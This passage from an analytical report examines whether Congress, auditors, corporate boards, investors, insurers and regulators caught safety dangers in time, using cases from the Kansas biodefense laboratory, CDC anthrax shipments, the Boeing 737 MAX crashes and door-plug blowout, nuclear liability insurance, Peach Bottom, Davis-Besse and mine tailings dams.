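KBIA (2012) reported that Congress held back further money until DHS revised its assessment. The new version put the chance of an accidental release over 50 years at 0.11%, or about 1 in 46,000 a year. This yearly estimate was about 1,100 times lower than the earlier one.

Some of the improvement was real. The Lawrence Journal-World reported that the designers had strengthened the building against tornadoes, using structural standards from the nuclear industry. A second panel examined the plans when they were 65% complete. The plans addressed the design problems that the first panel had raised, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Design, Operations, and Response Planning*.

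But the second panel did not believe the new number. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) called the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects". One problem was that the assessment treated failures as independent. Suppose virus can escape only if two filters fail on the same day, and each fails on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both filters will fail on one day in 10,000. But if the same careless technician installed both, they may fail together nearly every time, which raises the risk to almost one day in 100.

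The assessment also assumed, without much evidence, that workers in Kansas would make fewer mistakes than people with similar skills elsewhere. The calculation multiplied many probabilities together, so if just three of them were ten times too low, the result would be 1,000 times too low. A risk of 1 in 46,000 a year would really be 1 in 46, almost the same as in 2010. The panel made no such estimate, and it thought that the department had exaggerated some dangers, including earthquakes. But a member of Congress could not tell from the new figure how much safer the laboratory had become.

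Congress eventually funded the building anyway, with roughly $700 million for construction in fiscal 2014 and 2015. Waiting was also risky, because Plum Island was wearing out and the virus had escaped its containment areas several times. Both panels agreed that the country needed a laboratory of this kind.

GAO first warned of the danger in May 2008, and the safer plans were ready by early 2012, a response lag of a little under four years. That would have been dangerously slow at a working laboratory, but the Kansas site had no virus that could escape, and still had none at the end of 2026. Congress therefore caught the design problems in time, by the definition used for the other cases. It is less clear how much credit Congress deserves, because designers would have fixed some of the problems as they finished the plans. Congress never changed the location, which was GAO's main objection.

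### The finished building

DHS reported the laboratory complete in May 2022. It cost $1.25 billion, compared with a 2005 estimate of $451 million. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026) found that the building was not properly set up for work with dangerous animal diseases.

The Agriculture Department, which was to run the laboratory, had suspected as much and hired outside reviewers in May 2023. They found no major problems in the design and construction. But the records of the tests meant to show that everything worked contained 5 failures, 117 inconclusive results and 57 missing items. The department took over the building in February 2024 anyway, because it thought this was the quickest way to get repairs done.

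By September 2025 a contractor had listed 115 kinds of problem, many of them repeated in hundreds of places. Sixteen were serious enough that the laboratory might fail its licensing inspection. They included faults in the room seals and air pressure, which help keep the virus inside. The department's staff had also found 34 problems with handling animals safely, such as some pens that could not hold animals while workers cleaned them. The inspector general put the cost of repairs, repeated testing and idle laboratories at $78.4 million so far.

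These faults matter to the argument over the risk estimates because the second panel had warned that the 2012 figure would hold only if people built, maintained and ran the laboratory as the assessment assumed. A room that leaks air does not meet that condition, even if it was designed well.

The faults have not endangered any cattle, because federal rules forbid the laboratory to hold the virus until inspectors have approved the facility. The Agriculture Department planned to submit its test report in November 2026 and hoped for approval in spring 2027. It had no date for opening the highest-security rooms, where researchers would study viruses that can kill people. The approval requirement gave the department's own reviewers and contractors time to find most of the problems before the USDA Office of Inspector General confirmed them and calculated their cost.

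### Anthrax at the CDC

GAO also worried about laboratories that were already open. The number of high-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, grew quickly after somebody mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. In October 2007 GAO told a House subcommittee that no federal agency knew how many there were or was responsible for their combined risk. In 2009 it asked the White House to put a single body in charge of evaluating them. It repeated the warning in February 2013 and added that there were no national standards for designing, building and running such laboratories.

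In June 2014 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta tried a new way of killing anthrax bacteria and sent samples to colleagues in laboratories with less protection. Some of the bacteria might still have been alive, so dozens of staff had to be treated as possibly exposed, though none fell ill.

GAO's first warning came 80 months before this incident, but the scientists would not have learned from it that they should check their method. A national standard might have required such a check, but no one had written one. Accidents elsewhere were a more useful warning. In 2004 a Maryland laboratory sent live anthrax to researchers at a children's hospital in Oakland, California, who handled it as though it were dead. This was almost the same mistake, ten years earlier, and anyone who read about it could have decided to test every batch before shipping it.

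Inspectors had also found many laboratories breaking existing rules. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2006 review in which the health department's inspector general checked whether laboratories followed the security rules for dangerous pathogens. Eleven of 15 universities had not fully complied, and none of the eight other laboratories had. The inspector general imposed about $2 million in fines and suspended one laboratory's permission to hold the pathogens. These penalties were firmer than anything GAO could impose, but they mainly concerned security, and a secure laboratory can still ship live anthrax by mistake.

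Congress could not easily repeat what it had done in Kansas, where a single department was in charge of an unfinished building and Congress could withhold one appropriation. The other laboratories belonged to universities, companies, states and several federal agencies. They were already operating, so cutting their budgets could have made them less safe.

On July 11, 2014, four weeks after CDC staff discovered the anthrax mistake, the agency's director stopped all its high-containment laboratories from sending out biological material. Five days later, GAO told a House subcommittee that still no one was in charge of overseeing such laboratories nationally.

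## What did Boeing's board, its shareholders and federal auditors each catch?

Boeing's board, its shareholders and federal auditors all missed the fault that brought down two 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The auditors came closest, warning from 2011 that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was poorly supervising the safety checks it left to manufacturers. Boeing's directors seem to have heard little about aircraft safety before the first crash, and its investors heard less. After the crashes the board had a safety committee that met about every six weeks, but a panel still blew out of a MAX in flight in January 2024.

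### The flight-control fault

The MAX was an update of a 1960s airliner, with larger engines mounted farther forward. In some steep maneuvers the engines tended to lift the nose, so Boeing added software called MCAS that lowered it again by tilting the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and both crashes began with a false reading from that sensor. If the sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and would do so again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. The pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the motor that moved the tail, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

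In 2012, six years before the first crash, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that airline pilots would react within four seconds, and it later let MCAS move the tail about four times as far. The FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG).

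### What the directors heard

Most of what is publicly known about the board comes from a derivative suit in Delaware. In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let shareholders pursue their claim that the directors had breached the duty of oversight. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the account below is not a finding from a trial. In their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors pointed out that Zurn had seen only a partial record. The parties settled two months after the ruling, and no court tested the allegations.

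According to the shareholders, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the first crash and no regular time for discussing it. The audit committee, which handled general risk, reviewed the MAX program without mentioning safety. The first crash was Lion Air Flight 610, which went down on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after takeoff, with 189 people aboard (JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) gives the death tolls). If the shareholders are right, the board had no warning on record before that crash, so there is no lead time to measure.

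The directors had a warning before the second crash. The first crash was widely reported, and by mid-November newspapers were covering MCAS too. The shareholders alleged that the board held its first call about the crash 25 days afterward, with attendance optional. They also alleged that in February 2019 the board put off any investigation of its own until regulators had finished theirs. On March 10, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people.

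That gave the board 132 days to press managers to recommend that airlines stop flying the plane. The FAA had more information and also let the MAX fly. In November it had ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to a false reading, but the Ethiopian crew followed some of those instructions and still lost control. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer up to 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. Congress published that estimate a year later.

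### What investors could see

Before the first crash, Boeing appears to have told investors nothing that pointed to MCAS. Its annual reports treated accidents as a general hazard of the business. The shareholder proposals at its April 2018 meeting concerned lobbying, special meetings, the size of the board and whether the board's chair should be independent. Boeing's share price had risen by almost 90% in 2017, the year the MAX entered service.

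The share price between the two crashes is more informative, because by then anybody could read about MCAS. Boeing's shares rose 31%, from about $336 at the close on the day of the Lion Air crash to a record high of about $441 on March 1, 2019. Investors may have believed that the plane was safe, or that fixing the software would be cheap, which it might have been if the second crash had not happened. A share price reflects what investors expect an accident to cost the company, so even well-informed investors could have kept buying.

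Boeing had also reassured shareholders in a November 2018 press release that called the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies." In 2022 the SEC alleged that Boeing knew when it issued the release that MCAS posed a continuing safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegation. The rule against misleading investors thus led to a penalty almost four years after the statement, too late to help passengers.

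### What the auditors warned about

The FAA cannot check every part of every aircraft, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to manufacturers' employees. Under a program the FAA created in 2005, approved companies choose and supervise the employees who act for the agency. These employees are supposed to judge whether a design meets federal rules, even if that delays a product their employer wants to sell.

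Representative Daniel Lipinski worried that companies were choosing these people with little FAA involvement, and he asked the inspector general to investigate. The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011) reported that at one manufacturer, designated employees had made about 90% of the decisions on whether a new aircraft complied with the rules. FAA engineers, perhaps at a different site, objected that a designated employee had sided with the manufacturer against the rules on fuel systems. The employee kept approving data for the FAA for nearly a year before the company suspended that authority.

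The auditors also found 45 cases in the FAA's own reviews from 2005 to 2008 which suggested that the agency had not read a company's certification plan carefully in advance. In one, an FAA engineer missed that the plan did not show compliance with rules on flight controls. A computer tool meant to direct engineers to the riskiest projects gave a violation of the flight-control rules the same weight as a missing no-smoking sign. The FAA agreed to revise the tool, but did not expect to give it better data until late 2014 or 2015 at the earliest.

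Representative Peter DeFazio requested the next audit, the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015). The audit reported that the FAA had left its Boeing office, with about 40 staff, out of the model it used to estimate how many people it needed, so it did not know whether 40 was enough. About half of the 123 problems that FAA teams had found at five companies over two years were minor, such as a company putting its marketing name on a technical document instead of its official one. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 designated employees but had reviewed the work of only nine in a year, when a proper sample would have been almost 60.

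The auditors also read the companies' reviews of themselves, four of which recorded employees' concerns about "undue pressure". The auditors thought this pressure could lead people to rush safety-critical work to meet production schedules. FAA offices differed in how closely they read such reviews.

The FAA promised that by March 31, 2017, it would give its teams criteria and tools for focusing on the highest risks. It certified the 737 MAX that month, according to JURIST. The inspector general's staff reviewed the certification after the crashes and reported in 2021 that the FAA still had not put a risk-based approach into effect.

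The FAA had 88 months after the 2011 audit, and 36 months after the 2015 one, to repair its supervision before the first crash. The auditors' advice on how to do so was specific enough to follow. An official could have added the Boeing office to the staffing model in an afternoon and then argued for more engineers. But neither audit gave advance warning of the MCAS fault, because neither would have led a reader to ask about a sensor or a tail.

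It is harder to say whether better supervision would have caught the fault. A team looking for risky new features should have looked closely at new software that could move the tail without the pilots' command. But Boeing first described a weaker version of the software, MCAS, to the FAA and did not clearly explain the later change to everyone who needed to know, so even a better-staffed office could have studied the earlier version.

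Meanwhile, Congress was pushing the FAA to delegate more of its work. In May 2012 a committee of FAA and industry representatives, formed for a study that Congress had ordered, recommended that the agency expand the delegation program and use it fully. A law that took effect on October 5, 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, encouraged the FAA to delegate even more. Two members of Congress had asked good questions and received useful answers, but most of their colleagues had heard more from manufacturers about slow approvals than from auditors about inadequate scrutiny.

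### After the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and later than most other regulators. When the plane returned to service in late 2020, MCAS compared readings from two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly in response to one false reading. Regulators required these changes, which neither Boeing's shareholders nor Congress had brought about.

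DeFazio now chaired the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which investigated for 18 months. Its Democratic staff published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020. They blamed pressure to meet production schedules, faulty technical assumptions and a "culture of concealment" at Boeing, among other causes. They also criticized "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (quoted in the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020), much the same weakness that auditors had described in 2011.

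This time both parties acted, passing a law in December 2020 that required the FAA to approve each new designated employee and manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS. It also set penalties for managers who interfere with designated employees. The law came nine and a half years after the auditors first described the weakness. The inspector general made 14 further recommendations in 2021 and still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to old aircraft designs, as Boeing did with the MAX.

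The derivative suit settled for $237.5 million. According to The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability insurance, this was about the sixth-largest derivative settlement ever, and the directors' insurers paid all of it. The money went to Boeing, less up to $29.7 million for the plaintiffs' lawyers, and none went to the victims' families. The settlement covered about 1% of the more than $20 billion that the crashes had cost Boeing.

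The board dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, but he left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. His successor, David Calhoun, had been on the board since 2009.

The settlement also required Boeing to keep a board committee on aerospace safety, separate the jobs of chair and chief executive, and have at least three directors with relevant expertise. Boeing had announced the safety committee in September 2019, before the Delaware case began, so the second crash, rather than the lawsuit, was probably the main reason for it. The settlement made the committee harder to drop once public attention faded.

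### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon. At about 15,000 feet a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off and left a hole in the cabin. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the plane landed safely.

The plug was missing four bolts. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) recounts that the fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with faulty rivets. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, removed the bolts to open the plug, replaced the rivets and closed the plug without putting the bolts back. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers did not record the removal, and nobody did a quality inspection before the plane left. The inspection system had found the faulty rivets, but the repair created a more dangerous fault.

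In their 2015 report, the auditors mentioned a fuselage supplier where the FAA had checked none of the designated employees in fiscal year 2014. This doesn't show that they foresaw the blowout, because they named neither the supplier nor the manufacturer it supplied, and it was Boeing employees who left out the bolts.

The board acted very differently from the one described in the earlier suit. Its safety committee met within a day, and some members inspected the Renton factory on January 18. The FAA still did more to change Boeing's behavior. It grounded 171 planes within hours, and on January 24 it in effect capped MAX production at 38 a month, a limit that stayed until October 2025. By March its auditors had listed 97 alleged violations at Boeing and Spirit. The directors had insurance against the shareholders' suit, but Boeing could not insure itself against the production cap, so its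 managers had a strong reason to satisfy the inspectors.

### A well-informed board

Three public pension funds sued the directors again, and their complaint shows how much the board's information had improved. Safety was on the agenda of every board meeting, and the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Managers reported on inexperienced workers, Spirit's defects, debris left inside aircraft, and retaliation against employees who raised concerns. They were supposed to tell directors about serious incidents within 24 hours where practicable.

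Some of these reports described problems that people had caught in time. In 2023, for example, managers told directors about several defects in Spirit's parts that Boeing was already repairing. In October of that year, the board approved $100 million to support the supplier. Nobody knows how many accidents such repairs prevented. The engineers and inspectors who found the defects deserve most of the credit, but the directors could at least pay for a remedy because they knew about the problem.

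The pension funds filled 95 pages with reports of this kind and argued that dozens were red flags. On August 13, 2026, Zurn, who had let the earlier case proceed, dismissed this one. Under the bad-faith standard for the duty of oversight, a report counts as a red flag only if it resembles what later went wrong and makes the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies deliberate neglect of duty.

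| What managers told the board or its committees | Why Zurn did not count it |
|---|---|
| New workers, supplier defects, work done out of sequence | Business risks, which the law leaves to directors' judgment |
| The FAA had sent letters of investigation | The complaint did not show that directors knew the letters' subject |
| Workers were wrongly certifying steps as complete | Managers were already working on it |
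| Debris, unapproved parts, poor control of tools | No alleged connection to the missing bolts |

Zurn called these "yellow flags" at most. The funds also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn answered that production goals are business decisions, and that Boeing had repeatedly postponed its targets when problems came up. In December 2022, for instance, managers rated staffing, quality and suppliers as risks and moved the target of 38 planes a month from the end of that year to mid-2023.

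Of the items in the table, the false certifications are the hardest to dismiss as a safety matter. In 2022 managers described new training, simpler instructions and better tracking. In 2023 they reported that the error rate had been steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn saw managers steadily addressing a problem, but a safety engineer might have concluded that the remedy was not working and asked the directors to slow the production line. Fixing the false certifications might not have kept the door plug in place, though, because the workers never created a record of its removal for anyone to certify.

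The letters of investigation were more likely to reveal the problem. In a plea agreement that a court later rejected, Boeing and the Justice Department stated that since 2019 the FAA had taken numerous formal or informal actions over Boeing's policy on removing parts. Somebody at Boeing must have received these warnings years before workers removed the bolts without recording it. Directors learned from the annual compliance reports only that letters and notices existed. If a director had asked to read them, the board might have learned about the specific weakness behind the blowout, but it would still have had to get that weakness fixed.

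### What the duty of oversight rewards

A good argument for the 2026 ruling is that if receiving many reports could make directors liable, their lawyers would advise them to ask for fewer. Zurn worried about turning thorough reporting from a "best practice into evidence of disloyalty". The defendants argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Directors of a company that makes thousands of complicated machines will always have a long list of problems, and a judge who already knows which one led to an accident can easily pick it out.

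The duty gives directors much more reason to have a reporting system than to check that it works. Shareholders got a large settlement from a board accused of having almost no system for aircraft safety, but nothing from a board that had an elaborate one and presided over another failure. The distinction between legal risk and business risk adds to the problem, because inexperienced workers and an ambitious schedule count as ordinary business risks until they lead to a safety failure, such as a worker leaving out the bolts.

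Directors have other reasons to act, including the share price and the FAA. But a director who only wanted to avoid liability could have received the reports, asked a few questions, recorded that managers had a plan, and done nothing more. The duty probably helped put safety on Boeing's agenda after 2019, but the information directors then received was too general, or too far from the actual fault, to prevent the door plug accident.

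In July 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that investors suing Boeing over their own losses could not proceed as a class, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026). The investors had accused Boeing of overstating its commitment to safety before the blowout. Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case* reports that the court held that the investors and the trial judge had not met the standards in a 2013 Supreme Court ruling. A separate derivative suit in Virginia, over what Boeing's directors told shareholders about safety, survived a motion to dismiss in December 2024.

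## Have boards, investors or insurers acted before the harm in energy and mining?

The government had a larger effect than shareholder governance even in two of the best cases for it, both from nuclear power. Insurers warned about reactors before any private company was running one, but Congress relieved owners of the risk that had worried the insurers. The president of a badly run utility resigned after the nuclear industry's own inspectors criticized it, though a federal regulator had already shut the utility's plant. In mining, investors organized only after a dam collapse had killed about 270 people.

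### Why insurers would not cover a reactor

Until 1954 the government owned every American power reactor and would have paid for any accident. Congress then opened nuclear power to private companies. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's nuclear business, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that an accident could do more damage than any one contractor or insurer could pay for.

The Atomic Energy Commission let ten insurance executives study its records and visit its plants. They gave their first conclusions in June 1955, according to *Controlling the Atom*, an official history of early nuclear regulation. They thought they could insure the reactor itself much like a boiler. Claims from people outside the plant worried them far more, because a catastrophe, though unlikely, could be worse than any industry had known. They called it "absolutely necessary" for a committee of experts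 to keep reviewing reactor safety and for the government to license only reactors that met strict standards.

This warning was fairly specific, and it came 26 months before the commission first licensed a privately owned reactor to operate, in August 1957. When insurers won't cover a risk, owners have to carry it themselves, which gives them a reason to look harder at the danger.

Insurers tried to provide cover for nuclear reactors. In the mid-1950s, according to Butler's *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, a $5 million liability policy was "a big deal", and the most anybody could buy worldwide for a single risk was probably $20 million or less. Hundreds of companies therefore joined pools, many of them promising at least $25,000 per reactor. Together they offered $60 million, four times as much as any other American industry had been able to get.

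The possible damage was much larger. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of property damage. Some experts thought the probability too uncertain to put into numbers. Others put the chance of a serious accident at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion a year for each reactor. Even if every such accident were the worst possible, the higher figure gives an expected property loss of

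$7 billion × 1/100,000 = $70,000 a year.

A utility could have afforded a premium of that size, but the insurers refused because nobody could check the odds of an accident, and a single accident could cost more than all the insurers together had promised to pay. Their refusal is therefore good evidence that nobody understood the risk, but it does little to show that reactors were likely to fail.

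The insurers' refusal was also believable, because an insurer that declines to sell a policy gives up the premium. Manufacturers' and utilities' hesitation was less convincing, since they could hope it would bring government help. Representative Chet Holifield mocked companies that had campaigned for private nuclear power and were now "putting their big toe in the water". The president of Consolidated Edison, a large New York utility, told the committee that the shortage of insurance would not delay his company's reactor, though it might deter smaller companies.

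### How Congress removed the warning

The Price-Anderson Act, which became law on September 2, 1957, required the owners of large reactors to buy all the private insurance they could get, then $60 million. The government promised to pay up to $500 million more, and the law capped everyone's liability at the combined $560 million. If an accident had caused $7 billion in property damage, victims could have collected about eight cents on the dollar unless Congress voted more money.

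Without the Act, a reactor's investors and the manufacturers supplying its parts would have had to ask whether their companies could survive an accident. They might have insisted on a smaller reactor, a more remote site or several more years of tests. The Act gave them much less reason to do so. Insurers could also stop worrying about the $7 billion, because they would never have to pay more than $60 million of it. A state can thus weaken companies' financial reasons for caution without making the technology any safer.

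Congress had reasons to limit the industry's liability. When the Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1978, Chief Justice Warren Burger cited the industry's "categorical unwillingness" in 1956 and 1957 to develop nuclear power without such a limit. The Act may also have helped victims, because a small utility could never have paid $7 billion and its shareholders would not have been liable for the rest. The $560 million fund was probably more than victims could have collected otherwise.

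A lower court had found that the Act "tends to encourage irresponsibility" among builders and owners. Burger answered that the government still reviewed every reactor before licensing it, and that a utility might well suffer the largest losses from its own accident. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania the following year supported his second point. The cleanup cost about $973 million, while insurers paid about $71 million for liability claims and legal expenses, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). But the same paper puts the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than $200 billion, and in an accident that large, most of the loss falls on people outside the company.

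The Atomic Energy Commission also relied on companies' self-interest when it wrote rules for private companies holding uranium and plutonium. In 1955 its staff dropped detailed requirements for guarding the material. Harold Price, the official in charge, argued that the material was "more valuable than gold" and that companies would protect their investment. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, objected that an enemy might collect enough of it for a weapon. A company that let this happen would owe the government the price of the metal, a trivial sum compared with the damage from a bomb. Strauss eventually accepted the rule.

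Congress later gave owners back some of the risk. Since 1975, all owners of large reactors have had to contribute if an accident at any one of those reactors costs more than its own insurance covers. Arceneaux and colleagues put the total available in October 2020 at $13.4 billion per accident. The plant's own insurance would supply $450 million, and owners would contribute the rest, nearly $140 million for each of the 94 reactors then operating. The total is less than 7% of what Fukushima cost, and paying more would require approval from Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). But the requirement to contribute gives each owner a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

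In 1955 one executive asked for government protection only until experience reduced the risks to "reasonable commercial dimensions". Congress passed the Act in 1957 and has renewed it several times, most recently in 2024, and it now runs to the end of 2065 (NRC).

### Who acted first at Peach Bottom?

Reactor owners also watch one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded after Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit members' plants and report to the people who run them. INPO cannot fine a company or close a reactor, but its president can write directly to a utility's chairman.

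He did so in January 1986 about Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO had concluded the month before that the company's performance was still declining, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already had concerns, and the two bodies acted in turn over the next three years.

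| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1984 | NRC | Three fines for violations caused by staff errors |
| January 1986 | INPO | Letter telling the chairman that standards were "unacceptably low" |
| June 1986 | NRC | Assessment finding no evidence of effective management involvement in improving operations |
| March 31, 1987 | NRC | Order to shut both reactors |
| January 1988 | INPO | New letter condemning the company's management |
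| February 3, 1988 | Philadelphia Electric | Resignation of the president |
| April 1989 | NRC | Permission to restart |

The NRC was the first to punish the company and the first to remove the danger. INPO's 1986 letter reached the right person about five months before the NRC's critical assessment. But 14 months after the letter, operators on watch in the control room were still inattentive, and some had been asleep. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) complained that the company had let the problem continue for years despite repeated warnings to its most senior managers.

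INPO's second letter had more effect, perhaps because the reactors had been closed for about ten months by then. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote in it that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. On January 29, 1988, the Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) told the NRC that it was acting on Pate's recommendations "with a mandate from our Board of Directors". The company's president resigned five days later.

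The directors also had a financial reason to act that they had lacked in 1986. Earnings fell from $2.60 a share in 1986 to $2.33 in 1987, and the shutdown eventually cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That included its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history but only about 0.5% of the total cost. The company could not count on customers to pay for replacement electricity, because state officials had objected before the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987).

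Nobody was hurt by the operators' inattention, so there is no interval between warning and harm to compare with the time the response took. The plant might have run for years without an accident. The case still supports peer inspection fairly well. The regulator could close the reactors, but INPO's criticism came from other utilities, so the directors could not easily dismiss it as the view of government officials who didn't understand the business. The criticism would probably have mattered less if the reactors had still been earning money.

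### Davis-Besse and the price of stopping

Owners can also resist an inspection because closing a reactor costs them money. In late 2000 and early 2001, operators at several American plants found cracks in the metal tubes that guide control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran all the way around a tube, the pressure inside the vessel could blow the tube out and let cooling water escape. In August 2001 the NRC asked the 12 plants most at risk to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait.

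By mid-November only FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, still wanted to wait much longer, until a refueling stop on March 30, 2002. Operators had already found cracks at all six other plants of the same make. The NRC's staff thought Davis-Besse probably had them too, and drafted an order to shut it down.

According to the NRC's Office of the Inspector General (2002), in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, FirstEnergy had told NRC officials how much an extra shutdown would cost and warned that it might affect the winter electricity supply. A senior NRC manager then called the company's president and asked what the company could offer to avoid the shutdown order. FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on February 16 and to run it slightly cooler until then.

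NRC staff met to consider the offer and voted twice. In the first vote, three people wanted to issue the order anyway. The second vote was only on whether a tube was likely to blow out before February 16, and everybody agreed that it was not. The NRC accepted the offer but did not give the company its written reasons until a year later.

After the Davis-Besse nuclear plant shut down, inspectors found cracks in five of its 69 tubes. During repairs, workers also found an unexpected cavity beside one tube, where six inches of steel had corroded away. Only a stainless-steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick was left to hold back the water. GAO's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Plant* (2004) called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island.

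The inspector general concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The NRC's five commissioners rejected this. In Meserve (2003), *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, their chairman replied on their behalf that safety had come first, that the staff had predicted the cracks correctly, and that it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the staff by a cavity they had not known about.

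The commissioners were right that the draft order should not count as a warning of the corrosion cavity, because it concerned cracks. But the inspector general's point about money doesn't depend on the cavity. Officials told investigators that they had considered FirstEnergy's costs, and the agency had made reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" one of its goals. They had also chosen the December 31 deadline mainly because it was practical, so they could not explain why January would be more dangerous than December. FirstEnergy could calculate what an early shutdown would cost, but the NRC could not produce a comparable figure for the risk of waiting.

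Shareholder pressure probably made the company more reluctant to inspect its reactor. Before the 1990s, an American utility could usually pass the cost of a forced shutdown on to its customers. As states deregulated electricity, shareholders bore more of that cost. This gave reactor owners a stronger reason both to prevent faults that would force a shutdown and to delay looking for them. The regulator got the inspection done six weeks earlier than the company had planned, and nobody was hurt.

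### Investors and mine waste dams

Institutional investors have tried to find dangers across a whole industry. Mines crush ore to extract metal and often store the wet waste, called tailings, behind dams. On January 25, 2019, a tailings dam belonging to the Brazilian company Vale collapsed near the town of Brumadinho, killing 259 people and leaving 11 missing.

The Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's national pension funds responded by organizing 112 investors, who together managed $14 trillion (Global Tailings Review's *Lessons from Tailings Facility Data Disclosures*, 2020). On April 5, ten weeks after the collapse, they began asking listed companies to publish 20 kinds of information about every tailings dam they owned. The request covered each dam's location, size, construction and history, including whether an independent engineer had ever raised notable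 concerns about its stability or refused to certify it.

The investors contacted 726 companies but could not force them to answer, and 107 supplied data. In *Tailings facility disclosures reveal stability risks*, Franks, Stringer and colleagues (2021) combined the answers into a database of 1,743 tailings facilities, which nobody had been able to assemble before. Ten percent of the facilities had experienced a stability problem at some point.

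The rate was 18.3% for active dams built by the "upstream" method, which Vale had used at Brumadinho. Builders raise an upstream dam in stages, placing each new section partly on the waste already behind it, so the dam depends on the strength of that waste. Differences in age, height, volume, earthquake risk and weather did not explain the high rate. Upstream dams also had more problems in countries with strong governance, which counts against the industry's view that careful companies can build them safely.

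Other answers were just as useful to investors, who could take them to a board and ask for specific work. The owners of 501 facilities (29%) had not formally studied what a catastrophic failure would do downstream, and 137 of those facilities were still in use. Companies could not produce complete engineering records for 257 facilities.

The figures come from the companies themselves, and those with the worst dams may have been among the 619 that supplied no data. The request did not reach private, state-owned or abandoned mines. Companies had to report past problems even if they had since fixed them, and some were minor, so a reported problem does not mean that a dam is about to fail. Several of the researchers worked for the investors' initiative, though they published the data so that others could check it. *Tailings storage facilities, failures and disaster risk* recommends that future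 research rely less on what companies disclose.

The United Nations Environment Programme, a mining industry council and an investor network set up the Global Tailings Review, which published an international standard for tailings dams in August 2020. Companies that follow the standard must make a senior executive answerable for each dam's safety, bring in independent reviewers and publish information about the risks. The council's members, who include many of the largest mining companies, agreed to meet it by August 2023 for their most dangerous dams and by August 2025 for the rest. The standard is voluntary unless a government or lender requires it.

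The investors acted only after the Brumadinho dam failed. They had reason to act sooner, because dams had failed at Mount Polley in Canada in 2014 and at Fundão in Brazil in 2015, and Vale part-owned the Fundão mine. Only some governments acted sooner. Chile banned upstream dams in 1970 and Peru in 2014, but Brazil did so only in 2019, after Brumadinho.

It is harder to say whether the investors prevented a later collapse. Publishing a dam's coordinates does not make it safer, and the 2021 study was a single survey, so it could not show whether companies then strengthened their dams. A test like the one for injuries in American mines would take much longer because tailings dams rarely fail. The survey did give investors a list of dams they could ask about before a failure, whereas Boeing's shareholders never had such a list for its aircraft.

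### TEPCO's tsunami estimate

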